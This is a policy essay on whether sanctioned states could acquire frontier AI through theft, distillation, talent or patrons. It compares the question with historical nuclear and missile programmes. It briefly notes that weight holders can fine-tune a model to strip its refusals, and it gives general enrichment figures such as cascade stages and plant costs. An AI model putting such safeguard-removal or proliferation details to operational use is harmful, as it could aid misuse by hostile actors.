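# Could a rogue state shortcut its way to advanced AI? The claims and the evidence on state capacity

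## The claim and what building frontier AI requires

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, a standard that changes every few months. A few companies build these models, most of them American and most of the rest Chinese. For more than a decade, writers on AI risk and national security have asked whether an outsider could take a shortcut to catch up with these companies. The outsider is sometimes a heavily sanctioned state with weak science, usually North Korea, Iran or Russia, and sometimes a very rich backer with no scientific institutions. The worry is that either could skip the years of research behind today's models, because chips, people and finished models can be bought or stolen.

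"Rogue state" is a political label, unevenly applied, for a country that defies international rules and is under heavy sanctions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes handling AI much as states have handled nuclear weapons, including by sabotaging rivals' projects. In it, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define "rogue actors" as terrorist groups and small pariah states. That fits North Korea but hardly fits Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, and Yudkowsky and Soares even picture Russia among the powers enforcing it. The label is therefore a poor guide to what a country can do. A more useful idea is state capacity, which is the ability to organise people, money and materials to finish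 a difficult task, as distinct from the wish to do so.

### The argument at its strongest

The serious version of the argument assumes that North Korea would rely on others, such as the American laboratories, to invent advanced AI and pay for its development. Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training material. The finished model consists of these weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his warning on this fact in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that a model is a large file on a server, and that a thief who copies the file has matched trillions of dollars of investment and decades of work.

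The methods can leak as well. Aschenbrenner calls them algorithmic secrets, the technical ideas that make training work or make it cheaper. In 2024 he thought their loss was more urgent than the loss of weights. He wrote that thousands of people at the leading laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that a rival could hire one of them.

The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI capability also falls over time, a trend known as algorithmic efficiency. *Situational Awareness* estimates that it falls by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of three, each year. Yudkowsky and Soares write that each year's new methods often reproduce last year's best model with a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. After two years, the slowest of these rates would leave a tenth of the original requirement and the fastest a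 ten-thousandth. On any of these estimates, a country that can't build a particular model today may be able to build it later, although the frontier will have moved on by then.

The last step matters most for a country with few scientists. Aschenbrenner says he worries most about the theft of a model that can itself do AI research. A thief far behind in the field could run many copies of the model to do the work of the researchers it lacks. This would answer the objection that stolen tools are of little use to people without the skills to use them. But it assumes a lot, above all that the thief has enough chips to run all those copies.

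In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom left open whether building advanced AI first would take a very large research programme or only a small group, and he did not rule out a lone hacker. He thought it depended on the kind of system. One with many parts, each tuned and filled with knowledge by hand, would need a big team, while a simple system based on a few correct principles might not. He also thought a small project was more likely to make the final breakthrough if earlier progress was public. Development since then has mixed these cases. The public part of the recipe is fairly simple. Aschenbrenner sums it up as scaling up transformers, the network design behind today's language models, on internet text. But carrying it out takes a huge amount of hardware. Bostrom had allowed for this too, noting that the first such machine might need expensive supercomputers that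 nobody could scale up cheaply.

The most quotable version of the claim comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who write that if humanity wants to live, nobody can allow North Korea to steal 100,000 GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI work), set up a data centre and experiment with ever more powerful designs. They are describing what a ban would have to cover, not forecasting that North Korea is about to do this, and they immediately add that the same holds for any country and for any billionaire who can afford the chips. They also address motive, though not ability, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* on the book's website, where they argue that a rogue state's leaders would not want to race once they understood that superintelligence would kill them too.

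A sponsor is a backer who supplies what a project lacks. The billionaire, who has money but no laboratory, is one kind. The other is a patron state that gives a client chips, know-how or protection. A rich funder has to build a research organisation from nothing, whereas a patron state may already have one and need only decide how much of it to share.

### Building, possessing and doing harm

"Getting advanced AI" can mean three things, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

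- Building: training a model at the frontier, and doing it again when the frontier moves.
- Possessing: holding a copy of a near-frontier model that someone else trained.
- Doing harm: using a lesser model, perhaps one far behind the frontier, for hacking, weapons work or the like.

A copy of a frontier model is valuable because whoever holds the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, and the original developer cannot prevent this. But having the weights does not automatically enable the holder to make the next model, so the copy becomes outdated as newer models appear. Analysts measure this lag as the time between a frontier model reaching a capability and another developer's model matching it.

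Yudkowsky and Soares fear the building of advanced AI, while Aschenbrenner mainly fears its possession, chiefly by China. He also mentions Russia, Iran and North Korea as states whose hackers could exploit the same poor security. A commentary in the defence-policy outlet War on the Rocks (2025) likewise describes how Russia's intelligence services could steal American AI secrets to get ahead. Aschenbrenner concedes that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, without the recipe behind it would not have done much for China. He expected theft to become decisive later, with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI differ, and people dispute whether it has arrived.

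Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do far more harm with AI to guide it, for instance by using a pathogen. The Japanese cult made sarin with limited expertise and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Their argument applies to any model capable enough to help with such an attack, even if it is not a frontier model. It also explains why they think the public release of dangerous weights, which cannot be undone, may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

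The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. A North Korean hacker who uses a downloaded model to write better phishing emails does harm, but this is no evidence that North Korea could train such a model.

### The sceptics

The sceptical view rests mostly on hardware. One reply under David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023), an Effective Altruism Forum post about the terms of a possible AI moratorium, argued that Iran, Russia and North Korea produce no chips and are not particularly close to the state of the art in machine learning. It added that, given monitoring built into chips and restrictions on cloud computing, these countries had little chance of speeding up, and the problem could wait for years.

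The fullest version comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose members are themselves very afraid of superintelligence. Soares is MIRI's president. Their case starts with how few firms can make advanced AI chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the vast majority, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of them in just a couple of plants. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate production of the specialized memory. China is trying to reproduce each step, but its progress is slow. A state shut out of this supply chain could still work on methods that need less computing power, but the team thinks a "compute-poor rogue state" would need many years of research to offset others' advantage in computing power.

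Bostrom gives another reason for doubt. He observed that imitators usually gain on a leader, but that a follower who falls too far behind may no longer be able to absorb the leader's advances. If that holds for AI, a weak state benefits less from a leaked method than a strong one does.

This evidence is persuasive against the claim that a rogue state could build advanced AI, but much less persuasive against the claim that it could possess such AI or do harm with it, because a model file can be moved across a border without access to ASML's machines. The sceptics' arguments also rest on conditions that are easy to miss. The forum reply assumes that chip monitoring and cloud restrictions work. MIRI's team assumes a coalition that includes both the United States and China, which nobody has yet formed. They also concede that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful moving abroad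 would disproportionately help the state that receives them.

### What a frontier project consumes

Most accounts of what frontier AI requires start with chips, which are also the largest item in most budgets. Specialists call the computing power that trains or runs AI "compute", and measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Yudkowsky and Soares publish on their book's website, gives the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as about 990 trillion operations a second. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the leading companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data, and cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its benchmark scores. For that reason, they compare chips to enriched uranium. The comparison is good for building a model but weaker for possessing one,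 because each bomb needs its own uranium, while a copied model needs only enough chips to run.

Training one model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for months, and the same paper compares the energy used to that of the Hiroshima explosion. The harder part is delivering the power steadily to one site, with cooling, throughout the run.

Data looks like the easy input because it is largely internet text, which anyone can collect in bulk, though it was probably easier to obtain in 2020 than it is now. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that developers would run out of useful text. He said the laboratories were working on solutions that they no longer published, including training by trial and reward and training on text that models write themselves.

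Researchers are scarce, but the number who matter may be small. Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. He sees this as good for security, because a company can vet and watch a few dozen people. It could also mean that a foreign recruiter would need to win over only a few people.

Part of what those people know is what has failed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI research as tinkering without much theory, in which developers gather the text, run the chips and find out months later what the model can do. A successful run usually follows many others that taught the team what not to try, so the price of the final run understates the price of the project. Much of the resulting skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn from practice and colleagues rather than from documents. RAND, an American research organisation,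 makes the related point that a company can lock up a model's weights in one place, whereas algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how, are spread about. This makes the insights harder to protect, but a thief may get only one piece of a method and not know how it fits the rest.

Finally, someone has to coordinate all of this. Bostrom notes that the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, the vast majority of them construction workers or plant operators. A frontier AI project needs fewer people, but it too depends on workers who aren't researchers, including those who buy the hardware, build the data centers, replace failed chips and keep the project funded when a training run disappoints. This is where state capacity matters, because a government may have every item on the list and still fail to bring them together in the same place at the same time.

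Some inputs can substitute for others. Better methods reduce the number of chips needed, and Aschenbrenner thinks stolen algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger. The central question in the dispute is how far a much weaker state could rely on such substitution.

### Why China is a comparison

China is subject to American export controls, laws that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or services to listed countries or buyers. It resembles the states in the claim in that respect, and people often cite its AI companies as proof that sanctions do not work. But China has most of the other resources it needs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI development, says China has the technical talent, energy production and, for now, access to chips to be a genuine competitor.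 A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence about what Iran could do. China's setbacks are better evidence, because where export controls hold back even China, a state with fewer engineers and less money should expect to do worse.

China matters in two more ways, as a possible patron and as a source of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

### The routes

Copying is one of five shortcuts for a state that cannot build advanced AI itself, and it involves two techniques, fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. Anyone who has an open-weight model can fine-tune it to adapt it or remove its refusals. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires enough of the stronger model's answers but not its weights. The Cipher Brief's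 *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that used distillation to pass the reasoning abilities of its R1 model on to smaller models.

| Route | What it would bring | What the state would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Gather chips, by purchase, smuggling or rental | Compute for training and running models | Researchers, methods and an organisation |
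| Buy talent | Methods and tacit knowledge | Chips, power and experienced colleagues |
| Copy a model, by download or distillation | A working model, usually behind the frontier | The means to build the next one |
| Steal a model | Weights at or near the frontier | Chips to run it widely, skill to improve it |
| Lean on a patron | Whatever the patron agrees to give | Control over what arrives and when |

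Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* warns that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence might shrink so far that monitoring becomes impossible, and that terrorist groups might eventually be able to build it. For now, a state that uses one route mostly needs the others too. Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them, and a large stock of smuggled chips is of little use to a government that cannot find engineers to make them work as one machine.

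## How weak states pursued nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of weak states trying to acquire something that stronger states had invented. Since 1970, several governments with few scientists and little industry have tried to buy, copy or steal the technology for a bomb, and researchers have since studied archives and interviewed some of the engineers. The comparison with AI is limited, because a bomb design from 1945 still works, while an AI model soon falls behind. But the organisational problem is similar, because a government that obtains parts, drawings or foreign experts still needs its own people to make something work.

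### Why fissile material is the hard part

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain a fast chain reaction. In practice this means uranium-235 or plutonium-239. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing this material as the most difficult step in building a weapon.

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers must separate them by their slight difference in weight. Early American plants did this by gaseous diffusion, in which large compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers. Each pass separates very little (the separation factor is at most 1.004, where 1 would mean no separation), so a plant needs thousands of passes and an enormous amount of electricity.

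A gas centrifuge does the same job far more cheaply. It is a hollow tube that spins very fast, so the heavier uranium-238 collects towards the wall and the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine typically reaches a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Operators link the machines into a cascade, in which each stage feeds its enriched gas to the next, and 30 to 40 stages are enough for weapons-grade uranium, even with first-generation machines. The machines are mechanically difficult to build. Output rises steeply with speed, so the rotor has to be light and very strong, and a long rotor must pass safely through certain speeds at which it bends. The Manhattan Project failed with centrifuges because nobody could yet make a bearing reliable at such speeds.

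The plutonium route uses a reactor, which turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, workers can extract it from the spent fuel with ordinary chemistry, but the fuel is so radioactive that they have to handle it remotely from behind thick shielding. A plutonium bomb is also harder to design than a uranium one. Uranium can go into a simple gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium into another, whereas plutonium needs an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze the metal evenly from all sides.

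Neither plutonium nor uranium has proved clearly easier as a route to the bomb. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts six countries other than the United States that first succeeded with plutonium and three that first succeeded with uranium. Most states that wanted a bomb tried both.

### Leaders who get in the way

Hymans counts 17 dedicated projects, by which he means cases where a country's leaders decided to build a bomb instead of merely keeping the option open. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only three succeeded, and those took about 17 years on average. His figures for the ten are these:

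| Country | Start | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Bomb | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Bomb | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Bomb | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Unresolved when he wrote | 26 so far |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

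An average of three projects means little when one took five years and another took 29. The dates are also debatable. Hymans dates North Korea's success to its 2009 test because he regards the 2006 test as a failure, and he admits that every list of such projects is unreliable. The fall in the success rate is harder to dismiss, and he says the other available lists show the same trend.

Most experts had expected nuclear weapons to be easier to build than they proved to be. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to produce bombs. The novelist Tom Clancy wrote in 1992 that a sufficiently wealthy individual could build a thermonuclear weapon in five to ten years, but none is known to have done so. Graham Allison, who wrote a well-known book on nuclear terrorism, cited Clancy in support of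 his own warnings.

Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), attributes the slowdown to bad management. Scientists on a complicated project do well when they control their own work and when technical decisions rest on expert reasoning. Strong bureaucratic rules give them some protection, which Hymans finds even in the totalitarian Soviet Union. In what he calls neopatrimonial states, where one "big man" rules and institutions are too weak to restrain him, the leader can easily overrule the experts and promote flatterers. The more such a leader wants the bomb, the more he tends to interfere.

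Hymans considers other explanations and finds them insufficient. Money can't be the main one, because Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars and failed, and the states that succeeded were on average poorer at the start than those that failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promised not to build nuclear weapons, is also insufficient. It came into force in 1970, which fits the timing, but its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way. Inexperience doesn't explain the slowdown either, because most of the later states had run at least a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb, while the Americans, Soviets and British had started in a field that barely existed.

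China looks like a counterexample, since Mao's government was poor, isolated and very willing to interfere, yet it tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its own target. Hymans credits the project's head, General Nie Rongzhen, who valued expertise above political loyalty and told people that as a manager he was a servant. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would have run out of time. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading scientists and engineers from the nuclear programme to work on pig farms and badly set back the country's nuclear submarine project.

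This is a good argument, but other things changed along with the quality of management. Most of the early projects took place in industrial countries that had good universities and machine shops as well as orderly bureaucracies, and 17 cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages. Outsiders also ended some of the later projects by force. A war interrupted Iraq's work in 1991, and Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, which makes it hard to tell how well the Syrian project was managed.

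### Iraq and Libya from the inside

In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that both dictators had weakened their own state institutions so that nobody could challenge them. This helped them stay in power, but it left them without officials who could plan a complex technical project, carry it out and check whether it was working. The article summarises her book *Unclear Physics*, which draws on a decade of archival research and fieldwork.

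Libya was the worse case. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state during the 1970s, and the country had so few scientists that the regime hired foreigners, many of them Egyptian. Some of the Egyptians went on strike in 1977, during a conflict between Egypt and Libya, and apparently got better conditions. Libyan scientists often did not come to work, and the regime could hardly dismiss them because it had nobody to replace them. The scientists tried throughout the 1980s to produce centrifuges, without success.

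The Libyan regime spent enormous sums on equipment, but some of it broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Staff left other items unopened because they feared unsteady voltage would ruin them. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet-supplied research reactor because the Libyans could not filter its cooling water.

Libya then tried to buy everything it needed for a bomb from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who ran a black market in nuclear technology. Hymans reports that Khan's network sold Libya a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant and gave it blueprints for a nuclear explosive. The project still made almost no progress, and Gaddafi gave it up in 2003. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came to remove the equipment, they found much of it still in its original packing crates.

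Iraq had more scientists and a larger state, but its agencies spent their energy blaming one another. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein became more determined to get a bomb. In 1985 his leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. They eventually blamed another agency, but Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil ran it, and Saddam gave him control of the whole programme. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, though according to Braut-Hegghammer he never carried out the threat.

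Kamil also ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. According to Wood and colleagues, the centrifuge work began in the summer of 1987 and floundered at first, but several disaffected German engineers then helped the Iraqis build a modified version of an old design by Urenco, the European enrichment company. The Iraqis tested it just before the war of January 1991.

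Scholars disagree about how close Iraq had come to building nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would most likely have acquired them in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans thinks it was nowhere near acquiring them. By 1991 Iraq had produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. A crash programme to make one bomb from reactor fuel supplied by France and Russia had also stalled.

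Iran offers a rough comparison. It received its first blueprints and components in 1987 but did not begin testing its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, until April 2006, though it suspended enrichment for part of that time. A state with a single working centrifuge can therefore still be many years away from having a plant. But Iraq was spending heavily and had European engineers available. Braut-Hegghammer's date seems optimistic, but Hymans seems too confident that the project had already failed.

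Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer also disagree about what went wrong inside these programmes. Hymans blames leaders who meddled. Braut-Hegghammer found that scientists in Iraq and Libya mostly ran things without interference, and that neither ruler had a clear idea of how the work was going. In a talk summarised by the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, she added that neither ruler made the bomb his top priority. A weak state can evidently ruin a project through neglect as well as interference, and less meddling would not have saved Libya's.

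### Kemp's small teams

R. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of the centrifuge. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could block.

Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, a level that many or most developing countries could arguably match today. Milan's blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) gives some of the article's figures. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that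 enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

The centrifuge has stayed the same while ordinary manufacturing has improved, so tools that were once state of the art are now common. If a country can make its own centrifuges from ordinary goods, a ban on selling it specialized goods achieves little. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states want the bomb. He would still keep some controls, because they limit the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a weapon.

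American officials had worried about this long before. Union Carbide, a contractor of the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded in a now-declassified study that even an unindustrialised country such as Cuba could master the technology within eight years if a larger nation helped it. According to the National Security Archive, the company thought that a relatively underdeveloped country could manage a secret plant by itself, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly.

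In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp conceded that a state must still know how to run a research and development programme, and he named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose institutions had held them back. He expects this to matter in only a small subset of future cases. That may be right for nuclear weapons, but the claim about AI concerns precisely the kind of state in that subset.

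Kemp's sample also includes countries such as Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries and never built a bomb, so their success is little evidence of what Libya could do. The weaker states that did try to build one, including Pakistan, Iran and Iraq, used foreign designs, parts or engineers. They may have done so only because these were available. Still, there is no well-known case of a state with very weak institutions making weapons-grade uranium entirely alone, as the boldest version of Kemp's claim would require.

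### What the drawings leave out

Libya had the drawings and the machines, so it must have lacked something else. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi tried to describe it in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed bomb designers from the American weapons laboratories, who said they relied on judgement as well as physics, test data and computer programs, for instance when deciding whether a small change to a design would matter. New designers acquired this judgement by working for years beside experienced ones.

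MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped designing and testing, and retired without training successors, their skill could die out and later generations would have to reinvent part of it. In that sense, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons even if the documents survived. Hymans took up the idea and called this practical knowledge the real DNA of the weapons laboratories.

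They also pointed to countries that copied. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, and Hymans's table gives it four years from start to test, compared with three for the United States. Britain needed six years, even though British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Neither country seems to have saved much time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both countries had to build reactors and produce plutonium before they could test a bomb, and even a perfect description of the bomb would not have made that faster.

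People take some tacit knowledge with them when they move. Khan copied centrifuge blueprints while working for Urenco in the Netherlands, and he also brought home experience of the work and a list of European suppliers. The German engineers did something similar for Iraq. Such people are more useful than parts, provided that the buyer can recognise them. Argentina's president, Juan Perón, failed to do this when he gave an Austrian physicist named Ronald Richter a laboratory on a remote island after the Second World War. Perón later announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, but Richter had misread his own experiment. Hymans describes Richter as part con man and part madman, and notes that he had no peer-reviewed publications.

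For AI, this argument applies mainly to building a model, since a stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb design, is already a finished product. AI might also change the nuclear problem itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that language models may replace some of the tacit knowledge that weapons programmes used to need, by guiding less experienced staff through the work. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery suggests instead that states may struggle to integrate new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as weak institutions did with earlier ones. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is so widely used commercially that most states will already have people who know how to use it. This is plausible for calculations and design, but less convincing for problems like Libya's, where staff did not turn up and the electricity was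 unreliable.

### Does foreign help speed things up?

Matthew Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), studied what he called sensitive nuclear assistance. This covers help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help with constructing plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He argued that states that receive such help are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons because they can skip the hardest stages. He also argued that suppliers tend to help states that they could not easily attack and that share an enemy with them. France's help to Israel and China's help to Pakistan fit this pattern well.

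Montgomery took the other side in *Stop Helping Me* (2013), arguing that foreign assistance often fails to speed up a programme and can slow it down, especially under personalised rule of the kind Hymans describes. Imported equipment comes without the skill to use it, and a team that waits for deliveries may not learn to make or repair things itself. Leaders may also take the equipment they have bought as evidence of progress.

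Training scientists abroad can also backfire. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists and engineers to leading Western laboratories from the early years of its programme. Thousands of its scientists and technical professionals, including several key members of the original nuclear team, then left for better careers in the West. The physicist Ivan Supek stayed but became a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons. By the time Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, after India's test, Yugoslavia had lost many of the people who might have built it.

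Kroenig's and Montgomery's findings can both be true, because the effect of foreign help depends on who receives it. Hymans argues that such help can greatly speed up a well-run project but does little for a badly run one. Pakistan and Libya both used centrifuge technology that went back to Urenco's early designs. Pakistan built a working plant with it, while Libya left much of its equipment in crates. The average effect across such recipients will therefore depend heavily on which of them are in the sample.

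Two kinds of recipient also get lumped together in this dispute. A state that has engineers and lacks only one difficult component may gain years from a single delivery. A state that lacks almost everything will discover another gap after each delivery, and needs a supplier who will stay for a long time, which black-market dealers like Khan rarely do.

### Pakistan, North Korea and their patrons

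A backer can also help by doing nothing. Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) sorts states by how they pursue nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog summarise three of his strategies. A hedging state develops its technical abilities under cover of a civilian programme and puts off the decision to build a weapon. A hiding state works in secret and hopes to have a finished weapon before the world finds out. A sprinting state builds as fast as it can, with little concern for secrecy.

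Narang's remaining strategy, sheltered pursuit, matters most here. It requires a major power that knows, or strongly suspects, what its client is doing and tolerates it because it needs the client for something else. The patron can help without supplying any technology, by blocking sanctions or making an attack on the client too risky. Narang puts Israel, Pakistan and North Korea in this group, and all three got the bomb. The patron's priorities may change, so the client has to finish while the protection lasts.

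Pakistan had nearly every kind of help. Hymans dates its project to 1972, and India's test two years later made it more urgent. Khan brought the centrifuge designs back from the Netherlands, and he had considerable independence because his laboratory was separate from Pakistan's atomic energy commission. Pakistani buyers obtained equipment from Western Europe, and the Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan the path to high enriched uranium* reports that these imports allowed the country to build enough centrifuges to enrich hundreds of pounds of uranium. China provided a complete, tested bomb design, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an enthusiast's website. Better evidence of China's help is that the weapon blueprints Khan supplied to Libya contained Chinese text.

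The United States sheltered Pakistan for a while. It had cut off aid in 1979 over the enrichment work, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan as a base for supplying the Afghan resistance, and aid soon resumed on a large scale. From 1985 the law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents did so until 1990. By then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and, according to Hymans's dating, Pakistan had its bomb.

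This case partly supports both Kemp and Hymans. Pakistan was poor but made centrifuges work, as Kemp would expect, and did so despite European export controls. But it took 18 years, even with stolen designs, foreign suppliers, a Chinese weapon design and American tolerance, which is much slower than his cost estimate suggests. The case does not fit a strict reading of Hymans either, because the army kept protecting the programme even though Pakistan's politics were unstable and a general seized power in 1977. One well-protected organisation may be enough, even if the rest of the state works badly.

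North Korea is the strongest evidence that a weak state can build nuclear weapons. It began with help from the Soviet Union, which had trained its nuclear scientists and supplied a small research reactor in the 1960s. North Korea then built its own larger reactor at Yongbyon, which started up in 1986 and produced the plutonium for its first bombs. The reactor followed an old British design whose details were public, and it ran on natural uranium, so North Korea did not need to enrich the fuel. Choosing an old design helped it avoid much of the trouble that Libya had with its purchases.

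North Korea also pursued uranium enrichment. According to the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*, North Korea acknowledged this to the United States in October 2002, though its government later denied having done so. There were also reports in 2002 that it had been in contact with Khan. In 2008, Wood and colleagues wrote that no evidence of an enrichment plant had yet emerged. Two years later, North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern hall at Yongbyon that they said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

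China mainly protected North Korea. It did not want its neighbor to have nuclear weapons, but it feared a collapse on its border more, so it kept trading with North Korea and softened the pressure from other countries. North Korean artillery within range of Seoul also made an American attack unattractive, with or without China. North Korea conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

### Slow projects that succeeded

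North Korea was slow, as Hymans's account implies it should have been. It needed 29 years, and he counts its first test as a failure. He claims that such states take longer and fail more often than most analysts assume, not that they cannot build a bomb. The delay was an enormous burden for a country that went through a famine in the 1990s, but its leaders didn't have to answer to voters for it.

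Success depended on a government's determination as well as its competence. South Korea and Brazil had far better engineers than North Korea, but both gave up. South Korea depended on the United States, which pressed it to stop, and Brazil's new civilian government had little use for a bomb. A determined government with poor institutions can therefore acquire a weapon that more capable countries have decided not to build.

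Protection by powerful states also helped determine which countries had enough time to build a bomb. Of the three late successes, only South Africa did not rely on a patron's protection, and it was much better organised than the other two. Pakistan and North Korea worked more slowly, but powerful states tolerated their programmes for long enough. Iraq and Syria had no such protection. Iran had too little, and had not built a bomb when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025.

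Weak institutions still hurt a nuclear project. Libya wasted three decades, and Iraq got very little for its billion dollars. But other countries can't rely on weak institutions to stop a project, particularly when a patron provides cover and the leadership is willing to wait. North Korea could take 29 years because an old type of bomb was still good enough when it finished.

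## What copying foreign missiles and computers achieved

North Korea also needed missiles to carry its bombs. In November 2017 it tested one that could reach most of the United States, a remarkable result for a poor country under heavy sanctions. If North Korea built the missile itself, the test is good evidence for the shortcut claim, but experts still disagree about how much of the work was its own. The Soviet Union's attempt to copy American computers is a closer parallel to AI, because computers kept improving quickly while Soviet engineers copied them.

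### From the Scud to the Nodong

Apart from its warhead, a ballistic missile has three main parts: an airframe, a guidance system and an engine. Markus Schiller, a missile analyst in Munich, writes in *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* (2019) that almost any industrial country can build the airframe, and that guidance components have become fairly easy to buy despite export controls. The engine is the hard part, since a new one takes several years and hundreds of ground firings before its first flight. Schiller knows of no case in which anyone copied a foreign missile quickly, even with the original maker's help.

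In the usual account, North Korea learned to make missiles by copying the Scud B, a Soviet missile with a range of 300 km. Egypt supplied the samples. *Case Study*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates the transfer to the mid- to late 1970s, while *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, from the National Committee on North Korea, gives 1982 or 1983. North Korea flew three Scud Bs successfully in April 1984. From 1987 it delivered 90 to 100 of them to Iran, which fired at least 77 at Iraq.

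Schiller thinks North Korea never copied the Scud B at all. The Soviet army was replacing it in the 1980s and had a large stock to get rid of, and one report he cites has North Korea receiving about 240 and reselling about 100 of them to Iran. He explains most of the later missiles in a similar way:

| Missile | First flown by North Korea | Usual account | Schiller's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scud B | 1984 | Copied from Egyptian samples | Bought from the Soviet Union |
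| Scud C | 1990 | Improved at home | Soviet design of the 1960s, bought |
| Nodong | 1993 | Enlarged at home from the Scud | Old Soviet design, bought whole or assembled from parts |
| Unha space rocket | 2009 | Built at home with foreign parts | Much the same, with Soviet or Russian advice |
| Musudan | 2016 | Adapted from a Soviet submarine missile | Possibly North Korea's only original project |
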